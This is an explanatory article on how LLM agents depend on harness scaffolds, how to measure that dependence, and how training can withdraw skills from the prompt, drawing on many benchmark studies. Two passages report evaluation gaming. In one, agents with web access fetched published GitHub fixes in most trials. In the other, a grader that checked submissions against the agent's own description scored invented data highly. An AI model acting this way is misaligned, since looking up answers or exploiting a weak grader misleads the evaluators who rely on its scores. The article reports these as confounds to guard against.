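# Removing external scaffolds from LLM agents: what they keep, what collapses, and how to tell

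## What a scaffold is and what removing it means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps: the model calls a tool, reads the result, picks the next step, and eventually stops and gives an answer. By itself, the model cannot search files, keep notes from one call to the next, or run the commands it writes. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a pair, $\langle M, H \rangle$, where $M$ is the model and $H$ is the harness, the software around it. The paper divides the harness into six parts: what the model can observe, what enters its context (the text it is given at each call), the loop that orders the steps and ends the run, the actions the model can take, the store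 of state and files, and the checks on the model's work.

One example is an agent that answers questions about a code repository. *SWE-QA* (2025), a benchmark for such agents, contains 720 question–answer pairs over 15 Python repositories and emphasizes questions that require reading several files. Suppose a user asks where a program sets its network timeout and what happens when it expires. The agent has to find the setting, follow it to the code that uses it, and explain the result. It may search and read the files but not change them. In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) built four harnesses for such an agent, each adding to the one before it.

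| Part of the harness | What the software supplies | What falls to the model when this part goes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search and read access, safeguards on execution | Nothing: the tools stay in every version |
| State | Recent history, a progress ledger, detection of repeated steps | Keeping track of evidence and gaps, and not going in circles |
| Workflow | A fixed order: locate, read, connect, answer | Organising the investigation and choosing when to move on |
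| Verification | Rule-of-thumb checks on a draft, with a limited number of repairs | Judging whether the evidence supports the draft, then revising, searching further or finishing |

A scaffold is any outside support that an agent has while it learns or works, and the harness is one example. Withdrawal means removing one named support while keeping everything else fixed, either during training or once the agent is in use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that "scaffold" and "agent harness" often refer to the same thing, and uses "scaffold" only for prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The wider definition used here also includes rewards and practice tasks, which shape an agent from outside.

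The term "scaffolding" comes from research on how adults teach children. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, used it for the help that lets a child finish a wooden puzzle that would be "beyond his unassisted efforts". Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, credits Collins, Brown and Newman (1989) with the term "fading" for the gradual reduction of such help, and treats fading as part of what scaffolding is. Pea calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence", an ability that people and their tools have together. The repository agent's search tool is closer to distributed intelligence than to scaffolding, since nobody expects the model to learn to work without it. Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, observe that both human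 teachers and AI tutors find it hard to judge when to fade support.

### Four kinds of scaffold

Written guidance is text that people put into the model's context, such as a system prompt, a worked example, or a skill, which is a written procedure for one type of task. A skill for the repository agent might have three steps: search for the setting's name, open the file that defines it, and list every file that imports that file. Without the skill, the agent still has the model, the tools and the question, but whatever the procedure contributed must now come from the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. If training has already built the procedure into the weights, little changes. If the model was only following the text, the agent performs roughly as it did before it had the skill, and it may do worse if training has made it rely on the text.

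Harness control covers the decisions that software makes for the model, such as what to look at next, whether a draft needs more evidence, and when to stop. When this control is withdrawn, the model keeps its tools and makes these decisions itself. Yang and colleagues point out a problem with training a model on recordings of successful runs. The model in a recording may read three more files before it answers because a checker has just rejected its draft, though this can look like good judgement. Training on that recording teaches a model what to do after a rejection, but does not guarantee that it will recognise a weak draft without a checker.

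Outside feedback is information about success that does not come from the model, such as labels, tests, rewards from an environment, or human judgement. To score the repository agent, Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, compare each final answer with a reference answer and give it five marks, each from 1 to 20. The agent never sees those marks during a run, so removing them would not change how it works. Removing outside feedback does take away the usual basis for training. It leaves the ordinary results of the agent's actions, such as error messages, and any signal that can be computed from the model's own outputs, such as how far several of its answers agree.

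Whether information counts as feedback or harness control depends on where it enters. A unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code, is feedback when its result sets a reward in training. If the harness also runs the test on a draft and passes the failures back to the model, the test is also harness control, and removing it can immediately change the answer. Anyone who reports that an agent works "without tests" should say which of these uses they removed.

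Tasks and curricula are the last kind of scaffold, and the easiest to overlook. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Position* that human designers usually fix the pool of tasks, the rule for selecting among them, the method of learning and the measure of success. In STaR, a method for training models to reason, the designers provide a few worked examples and a larger set of problems with answers, and the model trains on its own solutions that reach the right answer. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own goals and stores what it learns as Python functions. According to Liu and van der Schaar, it clearly outperformed agents under outside guidance, including one that followed a curriculum designed by experts, though its designers still fixed the way it learned. Without the tasks its designers chose, a trained agent can still do the work that users bring to it, but to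 keep practicing it must find or invent tasks and judge which ones are worth attempting.

### Keeping performance and continuing to improve

Retained performance and continued improvement after withdrawal are easy to confuse. Retained performance is how well an agent that no longer changes does without the support. It is measured by comparing scores. The dependence gap, for example, is a model's score with a support minus the same model's score without it. Continued improvement is a rise in performance after withdrawal that comes from the agent's own further activity.

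STaR shows why retained performance and continued improvement are separate questions. If someone deleted the answer key when training ended, the model would still solve as many problems as before, but it would stop improving because nothing would be left to pick out the solutions worth training on. The reverse could also happen if an agent lost ten points when its skills were removed, then regained them by working out procedures for itself. So the argument that most "self-evolving" agents stop when their rewards stop is about continued improvement, and it gives no reason to think that these agents work badly without rewards.

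Written guidance and harness control affect the agent while it works, so removing them can change the next score. Rewards and practice tasks affect how the agent learns, so a single test of a fixed agent will usually miss their removal. To detect it, evaluators have to let the agent keep learning without them for a while and then test it again.

Even then, a plateau after withdrawal is ambiguous, because the agent might have stopped improving anyway. Liu and van der Schaar give two reasons why a fixed, human-designed learning loop may stop producing improvements with all its supports in place. The agent may meet new kinds of task that the loop does not suit, or its ability to produce solutions may outgrow its ability to evaluate them. Determining whether the withdrawal caused the plateau therefore requires a comparison with an agent that kept the support.

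### Improvement in weights and improvement in text

Where an agent stores its improvement also matters. Ren and colleagues write the agent at time $t$ as

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\Sigma$ for the structure around it: prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$. Self-improvement is then a lasting change to one of the two, while the other stays fixed. In slightly simplified form, a run of the agent yields a learning signal $e_t = \mathcal{E}(A_t, \mathcal{C}_t)$, and the signal feeds one of two updates:

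$$\text{weights:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}_\theta(\theta_t, e_t), \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t$$

$$\text{surroundings:}\quad \Sigma_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}_\Sigma(\Sigma_t, e_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of tasks or the setting in which the agent runs, $\mathcal{E}$ runs the agent there and returns the signal, and $\mathcal{U}$ turns that signal into a durable change. Of the four kinds of scaffold, written guidance and harness control belong to $\Sigma$, chosen tasks enter through $\mathcal{C}$, and outside feedback enters through $\mathcal{E}$. Ren and colleagues use another symbol, $X_t$, for the working state of a single run, such as a half-finished plan. The agent typically discards this state when the task ends, so a change in $X_t$ does not count as improvement.

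Suppose the repository agent, after a long search, writes itself a note that this project sets all its timeouts in one configuration file. The note updates $\Sigma$. On the next run the agent rereads it and finishes sooner, but the model is unchanged. An engineer could instead train the model on the successful run, which would change $\theta$. Ren and colleagues describe updates to $\Sigma$ as typically faster and easier to reverse, and updates to $\theta$ as slower, more expensive and more stable. Deleting the note therefore removes the improvement, and an agent that had improved this way for months could return to its starting point if someone cleared its memory.

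The report "the agent learned a skill" is incomplete because it omits where the skill is stored. Ren and colleagues treat a skill as a reusable update that an agent can store as an instruction, a memory entry, a tool, control logic or weights. Each of these survives a different set of removals. Who wrote the text also matters, because $\Sigma$ holds both the skills that people supplied and the notes that the agent made. Removing the human-supplied skills but keeping the notes is a much milder test than emptying the context.

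Internalisation is a move from $\Sigma$ to $\theta$. The model learns to do from its weights what a support used to do for it, and the evidence is its performance after the support is withdrawn. Guo and colleagues see planning, tool use, verification and error recovery moving into the weights of newer models, though they do not expect the harness to disappear. Sometimes the old support interferes with what the model has learned. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a model that had learned, on a legal benchmark, to recall and compare possible criminal charges itself. Reattaching the harness it had trained with disrupted that reasoning, because the harness retrieved similar cases that often clustered around obvious but wrong charges.

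### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. Given an input $x$ and a demonstrated response $y$, it adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$, the policy, is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a token. Reducing this sum makes each token of the response more probable, given the input and the tokens before it. Only $y$ is a target. If a harness's instructions appear in $x$, the model learns to act on them but gets no direct training in producing them, and this is one way in which dependence can arise.

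In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and a reward determines which ones training makes more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. Both raise the log-probability of tokens, each multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in reinforcement learning the text comes from the current model and the coefficient depends on the reward. The source of the text matters separately from the coefficient. In a comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, training on correct solutions sampled from the current model did about as well at first as training on those from the starting model, and clearly better later, once the two models had diverged.

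*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

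Take eight attempts at the timeout question, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less so. (The full method also limits the size of each update and usually penalises drift from a reference model.)

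If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, so versions such as the one in *F-GRPO* (2026) add a small constant to it. All the advantages are then zero, and the rewards do not change the weights. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so GRPO learns only from the contrast between better and worse attempts. In the training runs of *DAPO* (2025), the model got a growing number of questions right on every attempt, so the useful part of each batch shrank. *DAPO* therefore sampled extra questions and dropped those with all right or all wrong answers. This was the last in a series of changes, and it raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from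 42 to 50.

A scaffold can therefore matter to learning even if the finished agent will never use it. If a skill takes the model from no right answers in eight attempts to two, it makes the question useful for training. The question stops being useful if the skill is removed before the model can succeed without it, or kept until all eight attempts succeed.

Mishra and colleagues stress a further limitation of GRPO for agents. When the only reward comes at the end, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the repository agent writes a poor draft, the checker rejects it, and the agent then searches again and answers correctly, training reinforces the poor draft as strongly as the search that led to the correct answer.

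## Measuring how far an agent depends on its scaffold

An evaluator should measure dependence on the scaffold before training starts. If a trained agent does well without the scaffold, either the training worked or the original model never needed it. The evaluator can tell which only by also testing the original model without the scaffold.

The evaluator first lists everything that helps the agent during a run: prompts, skills, the fixed order of work, memory, checks on drafts, automatic retries, stopping rules, and any code that tidies or submits the output. The evaluator then arranges these supports as a ladder. The lowest rung gives the model only tools, each higher rung adds one support, and the top rung is the full harness. The same model attempts the same tasks on every rung. Yang and colleagues built four harnesses that form such a ladder: tools ($H_1$), state ($H_2$), workflow ($H_3$)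 and verification ($H_4$).

To measure how far an agent depends on its scaffold, everything except the scaffold has to stay fixed. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. They held constant the tasks, the model's weights, the software that served the model, the context window, the time limit and the random seeds. Each harness kept its own prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules, because those were what they were comparing. To study single mechanisms, they also built a small harness with context management, planning and a way for the model to find its tools, and turned off one of these at a time. Calls to the model to summarise old history counted toward the run's budget; otherwise, a version with more mechanisms turned on could score higher simply by using more computation.

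Access to the answers can also distort the measurement, since an agent that can look up the solution needs little support. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. The model's settings also affect the results. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that a Qwen model writes before it answers, its score fell by 11 points in a minimal harness and rose by 2 to 3 points in two fuller ones. Results from a ladder measured with reasoning on may therefore not hold with reasoning off.

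### The dependence gap and the range

Write $S(M, H_i)$ for the score of model $M$ on rung $i$. The dependence gap between two rungs, and the range across the whole ladder, are

$$\mathrm{Gap}(M; i, j) = S(M, H_i) - S(M, H_j) \quad (i > j), \qquad \mathrm{Range}(M) = \max_i S(M, H_i) - \min_i S(M, H_i).$$

The gap is positive when the extra support helps and negative when it hinders. Yang and colleagues scored a 9-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter model on the ladder before training them, using SWE-QA and a related benchmark, SWE-QA-Pro. Scores are out of 100.

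| Untrained model and benchmark | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_3$ | $H_4$ | Gap, $H_4 - H_1$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, SWE-QA | 59.93 | 62.92 | 67.28 | 66.79 | 6.86 | 7.35 |
| 9B, SWE-QA-Pro | 57.96 | 63.19 | 66.40 | 66.39 | 8.43 | 8.44 |
| 35B, SWE-QA | 78.14 | 75.66 | 75.72 | 76.23 | −1.91 | 2.48 |
| 35B, SWE-QA-Pro | 72.16 | 73.58 | 74.30 | 73.53 | 1.37 | 2.14 |

For the 9B model on SWE-QA, the full-ladder gap is 66.79 − 59.93 = 6.86. The range is slightly larger, 67.28 − 59.93 = 7.35, because the best score came on the third rung. Between neighbouring rungs, adding state raises the score by 2.99 points, adding workflow raises it by 4.36, and adding verification lowers it by 0.49. That drop is too small to interpret from one pass over 720 questions per rung, but it gives no reason to think that this model needs the verifier.

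The 35B model did best on SWE-QA with bare tools. If a trained version kept its score after the harness was removed, that would show very little, because the untrained model already did better without it.

A small gap can also mean that the model fails equally everywhere. A model that scores 10 on every rung has a gap and a range of zero, but that doesn't make it independent. In *MedicalHarness*, Gemma4-26B came close to this on a set of clinical data workflows, scoring 0.00 or 0.01 out of 1 under four quite different harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw and Codex). The tasks gave credit only for complete success, which the model almost never achieved. The share of correct items it found, a measure of partial progress, still varied from 0.20 to 0.32. For this reason Yang and colleagues read the range together with the bare-tools score and the full table. They hoped training would produce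 high scores with a small range, and it partly did.

The order of the rungs also affects the result. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added components one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a command line, and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. With Qwen3.7-Max, structured file tools raised the score by 4.57 points, and subagents (helper runs of the model with their own instructions) designed for this task raised it by 5.91. Compressing the history lowered it by 4.86. The two gains sum to 10.48 points, but all the components together raised the score by only 7.37. A nested ladder therefore measures what a support adds to the rungs below it, which may differ from what it would add alone. An evaluator who plans to withdraw one support from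 a full harness should also test the full harness with only that support missing.

### How much the harness changes a benchmark score

Many benchmark results compare whole harnesses around the same model. The largest group uses SWE-bench and its variants, in which an agent tries to fix real problems reported on GitHub and tests check whether the fix works. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Six leading models in SEAL differed by only 4.9 points. From cases like this, they argue that the harness often affects the score more than the model does, among comparable frontier models on long tasks. They want researchers either to run every model in one specified harness or to vary both and report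 how much each contributes. The SWE-bench Pro figures come from a public leaderboard, so they do not show how much scores vary between runs of the same harness.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) held more conditions constant in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. They ran seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on 350 GitHub problems, three times each, using the same task prompt and time limit. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the best harness solved 62.8% and the worst 38.5%, a difference of 24.3 points. With each of the other two models, the difference was 10.2 points. Much of this comes from one harness, GenericAgent, which finished last with every model and also cost the least to run. Without it and a variant of it, the differences shrink to 10.3, 4.4 and 5.6 points.

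The main evidence on the other side comes from Liu and Han. They ran seven models in Claude Code, a full commercial harness; mini-SWE-agent, a nearly bare one; and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. On the 45 hardest code-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run with nothing changed altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also altered 13%, while swapping the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models, even though Claude Code sends the model 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Liu and Han also removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, and separately the shell, and Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on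 the 45 hard tasks.

The harness did affect results, but only in particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses, probably because Claude Code asked the model to continue when a response hit the length limit and OpenCode did not. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

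These studies conflict less than they seem to. A harness that is poorly suited to the task, or that drops a response halfway, can cost a model 10 or 20 points. Among mature coding harnesses the differences are mostly small, and their direction depends on the model. Wang and colleagues give a formula that separates these effects. For model $m$ under harness $h$ in run $\sigma$, they write the average score as

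$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ the effect of the model, $\beta_h$ the effect of the harness, $\gamma_{mh}$ the extra effect of that particular pairing, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ the variation between runs. Averaged over runs, the gap between harnesses $i$ and $j$ for model $m$ is then

$$(\beta_i - \beta_j) + (\gamma_{mi} - \gamma_{mj}).$$

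The pairing terms are not all zero, so the dependence gap differs between models, and an evaluator needs to build a ladder for each model instead of looking up a shared value. In the medical tasks, harness and pairing together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and the model and chance accounted for the rest. This does not refute Zhang, Xu and colleagues, because their claim covers only models of similar strength, and the five medical models ranged from 26 to 120 billion parameters.

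### Stronger models and complex harnesses

If models are learning to do what harnesses once did for them, the gap should shrink as models improve, and on code repair it mostly does. Hu and colleagues compared published results on SWE-bench Verified and found that OpenHands, a fuller harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 5.5 points with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own runs on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. This second trend is weaker evidence because it rests on a change of about ten tasks.

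The DeepSeek models did not follow this pattern. OpenCode barely helped the oldest of them, DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle generations more, and was almost level with mini-SWE-agent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest a threshold effect, in which a weak model cannot use a complex harness and a strong one can solve many of the tasks without it. Another exception was the weakest model Liu and Han tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which did 4.7 points worse in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the larger task set.

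The trend reverses on less familiar work. Only the stronger models gained consistently from OpenCode on ProgramBench and on GitTaskBench, where the agent must use a repository to complete an open-ended task. For example, on the full ProgramBench, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.68 in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 45.14 to 52.48. Hu and colleagues note that code repair has a fairly fixed routine and that developers may have trained recent models specifically for it. A model could look independent on SWE-bench because it was trained on that routine, and still depend heavily on its harness for other work. The ladder should use the tasks the agent will work on.

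### What full and bare harnesses hide

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of scaffolding levels affects the conclusion. In its benchmark, an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading summary rows. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove what does not belong and submit the cleaned records. The paper defines three levels of scaffolding by who makes these decisions.

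| Level | What the harness does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, fetches all pages, removes duplicates and summary rows, submits | Fills in a template |
| L1 | Fetches pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after an error |
| L2 | Passes tool calls to the service | Everything, including writing out the full cleaned set and submitting it |

At L0, all seven models tested submitted byte-for-byte identical data in all five runs. On the published leaderboard, two frontier models each averaged 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness produced these results, so the scores don't measure how the models would perform without it.

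Over five tasks at L2, Claude Fable 5 averaged an $F_1$ of 0.974, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.000. $F_1$ combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent submitted. Llama had obtained about 83% of the records at L1, but at L2 it submitted an empty set because it failed at the clerical job of writing the records out again, so the zeros don't show that the two models made bad decisions. On the task with duplicates, GPT-4o failed to recover from an error, which is what the benchmark was meant to test. In 30 repeat runs, it succeeded in all 14 where it at some point changed a page number that was off by one, and failed in all 16 where it never did. An L2 score alone doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from Llama's.

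L1 was supposed to separate them by leaving the model one meaningful decision. It failed because the models never chose to skip in 120 runs. An evaluator who adds an intermediate level like this should check that models make different choices at that level and that the choice affects the score.

Clerical errors can also cause most of the failures on the bottom rung in ordinary coding tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested GLM 5.1 in two versions of the OpenClaw harness. In the bare version, the model had to write its fix as a patch, a text file listing changed lines in a strict format. In the full version, it edited the files directly and the software produced the patch. The success rate was 19.3% in the bare version and 71.2% in the full one. Most of this 52-point gap was a formatting problem, because 69.1% of the bare version's patches were too malformed to apply. Among the remaining tasks,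 about 62% succeeded, compared with about 72% in the full version, though this comparison is rough because those tasks may have been easier. In the medical study, too, harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer than in how good the answers were. It is safer to leave file handling and submission in the harness on every rung, and to report separately how often the agent submits anything usable.

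A ladder also needs a scorer that checks whether the work is correct. The original scorer in the trade-data benchmark compared the submission with the agent's own description of it, and gave 0.987 to both the correct records and an invented set. At L2 it gave Llama 0.523 on a task where Llama's true score was zero. With such a scorer, an agent could appear to keep half its performance after the scaffold was removed when it had kept none. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tried the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with a sounder scorer. Changing the scaffold moved one model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they had only 15 tasks for each combination, so the difference could be noise.

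### Removing tools from a working agent

Every rung of the ladder keeps the agent's tools. In *EvoTER*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing tools from an agent that controls a simulated household robot. The agent combines a fixed language model with a library of skills that it wrote from earlier experience. Its tools handle perception, movement planning, and direct control through a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements. They removed one group of tools at a time on ten tasks, with five trials of each, and left the skill library unchanged. The agent could replan with the remaining tools.

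| Tools removed | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Perception | 50% |
| Planning | 40% |
| VLA | 28% |

Success fell on all ten tasks in every condition, so replanning did not make up for the loss. The size of the drop varied widely between tasks, and although removing the planning tools looked safer on average than removing the VLA model, it was not safer for every task. When sorting bottles for recycling, the agent failed every trial without the planning tools but succeeded in 80% of trials without the VLA model. When stirring vegetables, it failed every trial without the VLA model and succeeded in one of five without the planning tools.

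The cause of the drop is less clear. Some tasks may be impossible with the remaining tools. The agent's skills were also written for a full set of tools, and it could not revise them during the test, so it may have lost some performance by following instructions that no longer applied. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the removals with an empty skill library, which would have helped separate these explanations.

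### The Scaffolding Brittleness Index

All the measurements so far test a fixed agent with different supports. *Generative World Models of Tasks* (Hill, 2025) proposes the Scaffolding Brittleness Index for agents that learn with different supports. Hill's example is robot football, where the scaffold breaks a goal such as scoring into smaller steps and rewards each one. The index compares the final performance of three agents: one trained with the full scaffold ($P_{\text{full}}$), one trained while designers partly removed it ($P_{\text{faded}}$), and one trained with a poor or deliberately wrong breakdown of the task ($P_{\text{wrong}}$). Similar results across the three would suggest that the agents had learned the strategy itself instead of fitting their behaviour to the scaffold.

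Hill did not measure the index, and none of the harness studies above reports a value for it. Hill also gave no formula for combining the three results into one number, so two teams could calculate the index differently. Measuring it would also take a lot of compute, because it needs three training runs, while the dependence gap needs none.

The wrong scaffold is still useful, and evaluators could use one to test a fixed agent. If the repository agent scores the same with and without a skill that describes where to search, it may already know the procedure, it may be ignoring the text, or it may follow whatever it reads and the skill happened to add nothing. Giving it a skill with a misleading procedure would help distinguish the third possibility from the first two. If the score drops sharply, the agent is still following the text, even though its dependence gap is zero.

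## Withdrawing written guidance during reinforcement learning

If an agent has a large dependence gap on its skills, one remedy is to keep training it with the same outside reward while removing only the skill text from the prompt. The goal is a model that scores as well without the text as with it.

Most of the experiments use ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs, such as heating a cup and putting it in the fridge. It has six types of task: Pick, Look, Clean, Heat, Cool and Pick2, in which the agent must place two objects. The score is the percentage of tasks completed. A typical skill for Clean tasks is an instruction to go straight to the nearest sink once the agent is holding the object. The models are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

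### Why guidance helps at first

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, in which some attempts succeed and others fail. Suppose each of $n$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$. All of them succeed with probability $p^n$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

For groups of eight attempts, this gives:

| Success rate $p$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
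|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

With eight attempts per task, a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails every attempt in about two-thirds of its groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. If a skill raises its success rate to 50%, almost every group contains both successes and failures, so the model can learn from it. Without the skill, the model would need about 95 attempts per task to have the same chance of a mixed group.

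The table also shows when guidance starts to hinder training. Once the model succeeds half the time by itself, a skill that lifts it to 95% cuts the share of useful groups from 0.99 to 0.34. The share peaks at a 50% success rate but changes little around it, so there is little reason to aim for exactly 50%. *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and warns that it does not prove that training will converge or justify holding every task at 50%.

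Shi and colleagues also give an example in which the skills that help a model most with a task aren't the best ones to train it with. They had a fixed 1.5B model clean a potato and put it in the fridge. It succeeded in one of eight attempts without help, in four with a short set of rules drawn from its own recent attempts, and in seven with a ready-made library of 55 skills. The library was best for completing the task, but the rules were more useful for training because they produced equal numbers of successes and failures to compare. Over full training runs, models that started with the ready-made library ended at 70.2% without skills, compared with 80.7% for models that started with no skills. The two sets of runs also had different limits on library size, so the starting library may not explain all of the difference.

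A mixed group only guarantees that the model learns something. With a skill in the prompt, the update directly makes successful actions more likely given the task and the skill together, but not given the task alone. Any benefit after withdrawal depends on the two prompts sharing the same weights. Shi and colleagues found some evidence of this transfer. They took successful attempts that a model had made with skills and measured how much less probable those attempts became when the skills were removed from the prompt. After 50 steps of training with skills, this difference had shrunk by 38%, though the test covered only 24 attempts from two games.

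### How SKILL0 withdraws its skills

In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) remove the skills in stages, so that the model has none by the end of training. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters for at most 180 steps. The ALFWorld library had six skill files, and before training they set aside tasks to test each one, such as heating tasks for the file about heating.

Every ten steps, the training software runs the current model on each set of test tasks with and without skills. The helpfulness of file $k$ is the difference:

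$$\Delta_k = \text{Acc}_k^{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_k^{\text{without}}.$$

The software then filters, ranks and selects. It drops every file whose helpfulness is zero or negative, sorts the rest from most to least helpful, and keeps as many from the top as the current budget allows. With $N$ files and $N_S$ stages, the budget in stage $s$ is

$$M^{(s)} = \left\lceil N \cdot \frac{N_S - s}{N_S - 1} \right\rceil,$$

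where the brackets mean rounding up. Six files and three stages give budgets of 6, 3 and 0.

Suppose a test in the second stage gives the six files scores of +12, +8, +5, +2, 0 and −3 points. The filter removes the last two. The budget of three then removes the file that scored +2, although it still helps. The third stage removes every file, regardless of score. Because the budget shrinks on a fixed schedule, Lu and colleagues' description of the method as withdrawing a skill only when the model no longer benefits from it is true only of the filter.

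The test also doesn't isolate each file's effect. In the published algorithm, the "with" condition supplies all the active files, so a file can pass because of help from another.

For every type of task, helpfulness was low at first because the model had not yet learned to use the skills, grew as the model learned to follow them, and returned towards zero as the budget shrank. The model seems to have internalised the skills, rather than stopped reading them or begun to do worse with them, because its score without skills climbed until it caught up with its score with them. The 3B model finished at 87.9% without skills, against 78.2% for a model that had the same kind of training but never saw any skills.

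### What happens under other schedules

Lu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time and tested each resulting 3B model with and without skills.

| Training on ALFWorld | With skills | Without skills | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, budget 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 | +1.6 |
| Constant budget 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 | −13.3 |
| Retained files chosen at random | 76.6 | 62.9 | −13.7 |
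| No filter | 81.6 | 78.9 | −2.7 |
| Slower budget 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 | +0.8 |
| No skills at any time | – | 78.9 | – |

Another version, which kept the full skill set throughout training and had no filter, lost 12.3 points when its skills were removed. A constant budget looks as good as the full method when skills are in the prompt, but does worse without them than a model that never had skills. Keeping the guidance throughout training therefore did more harm than good.

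The effect of removing the skills varied widely by task type, which the average does not show. After training with a constant budget, removal cut success on Heat tasks from 95.2% to 25.8% and on Cool tasks from 74.1% to 36.7%, while success on Clean and Pick2 tasks rose slightly. An evaluator who tested only Clean and Pick2 would have concluded that the model no longer needed the skills.

The random version is harder to explain because it was the most dependent of all, even though it followed the same 6, 3, 0 budget and so also ended with a stage without skills. Evidently, a final stage without guidance is not enough, and it also matters which guidance the model had before.

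With the slower schedule, the model performed almost equally poorly with and without skills. This goes against the theoretical argument in *SKILL0*, which favours more stages because each one then removes less. One possible reason is that five stages leave only a fifth of training for practice without skills, instead of a third. Lu and colleagues did not test a longer run, which would separate the effect of more stages from that of less practice without skills.

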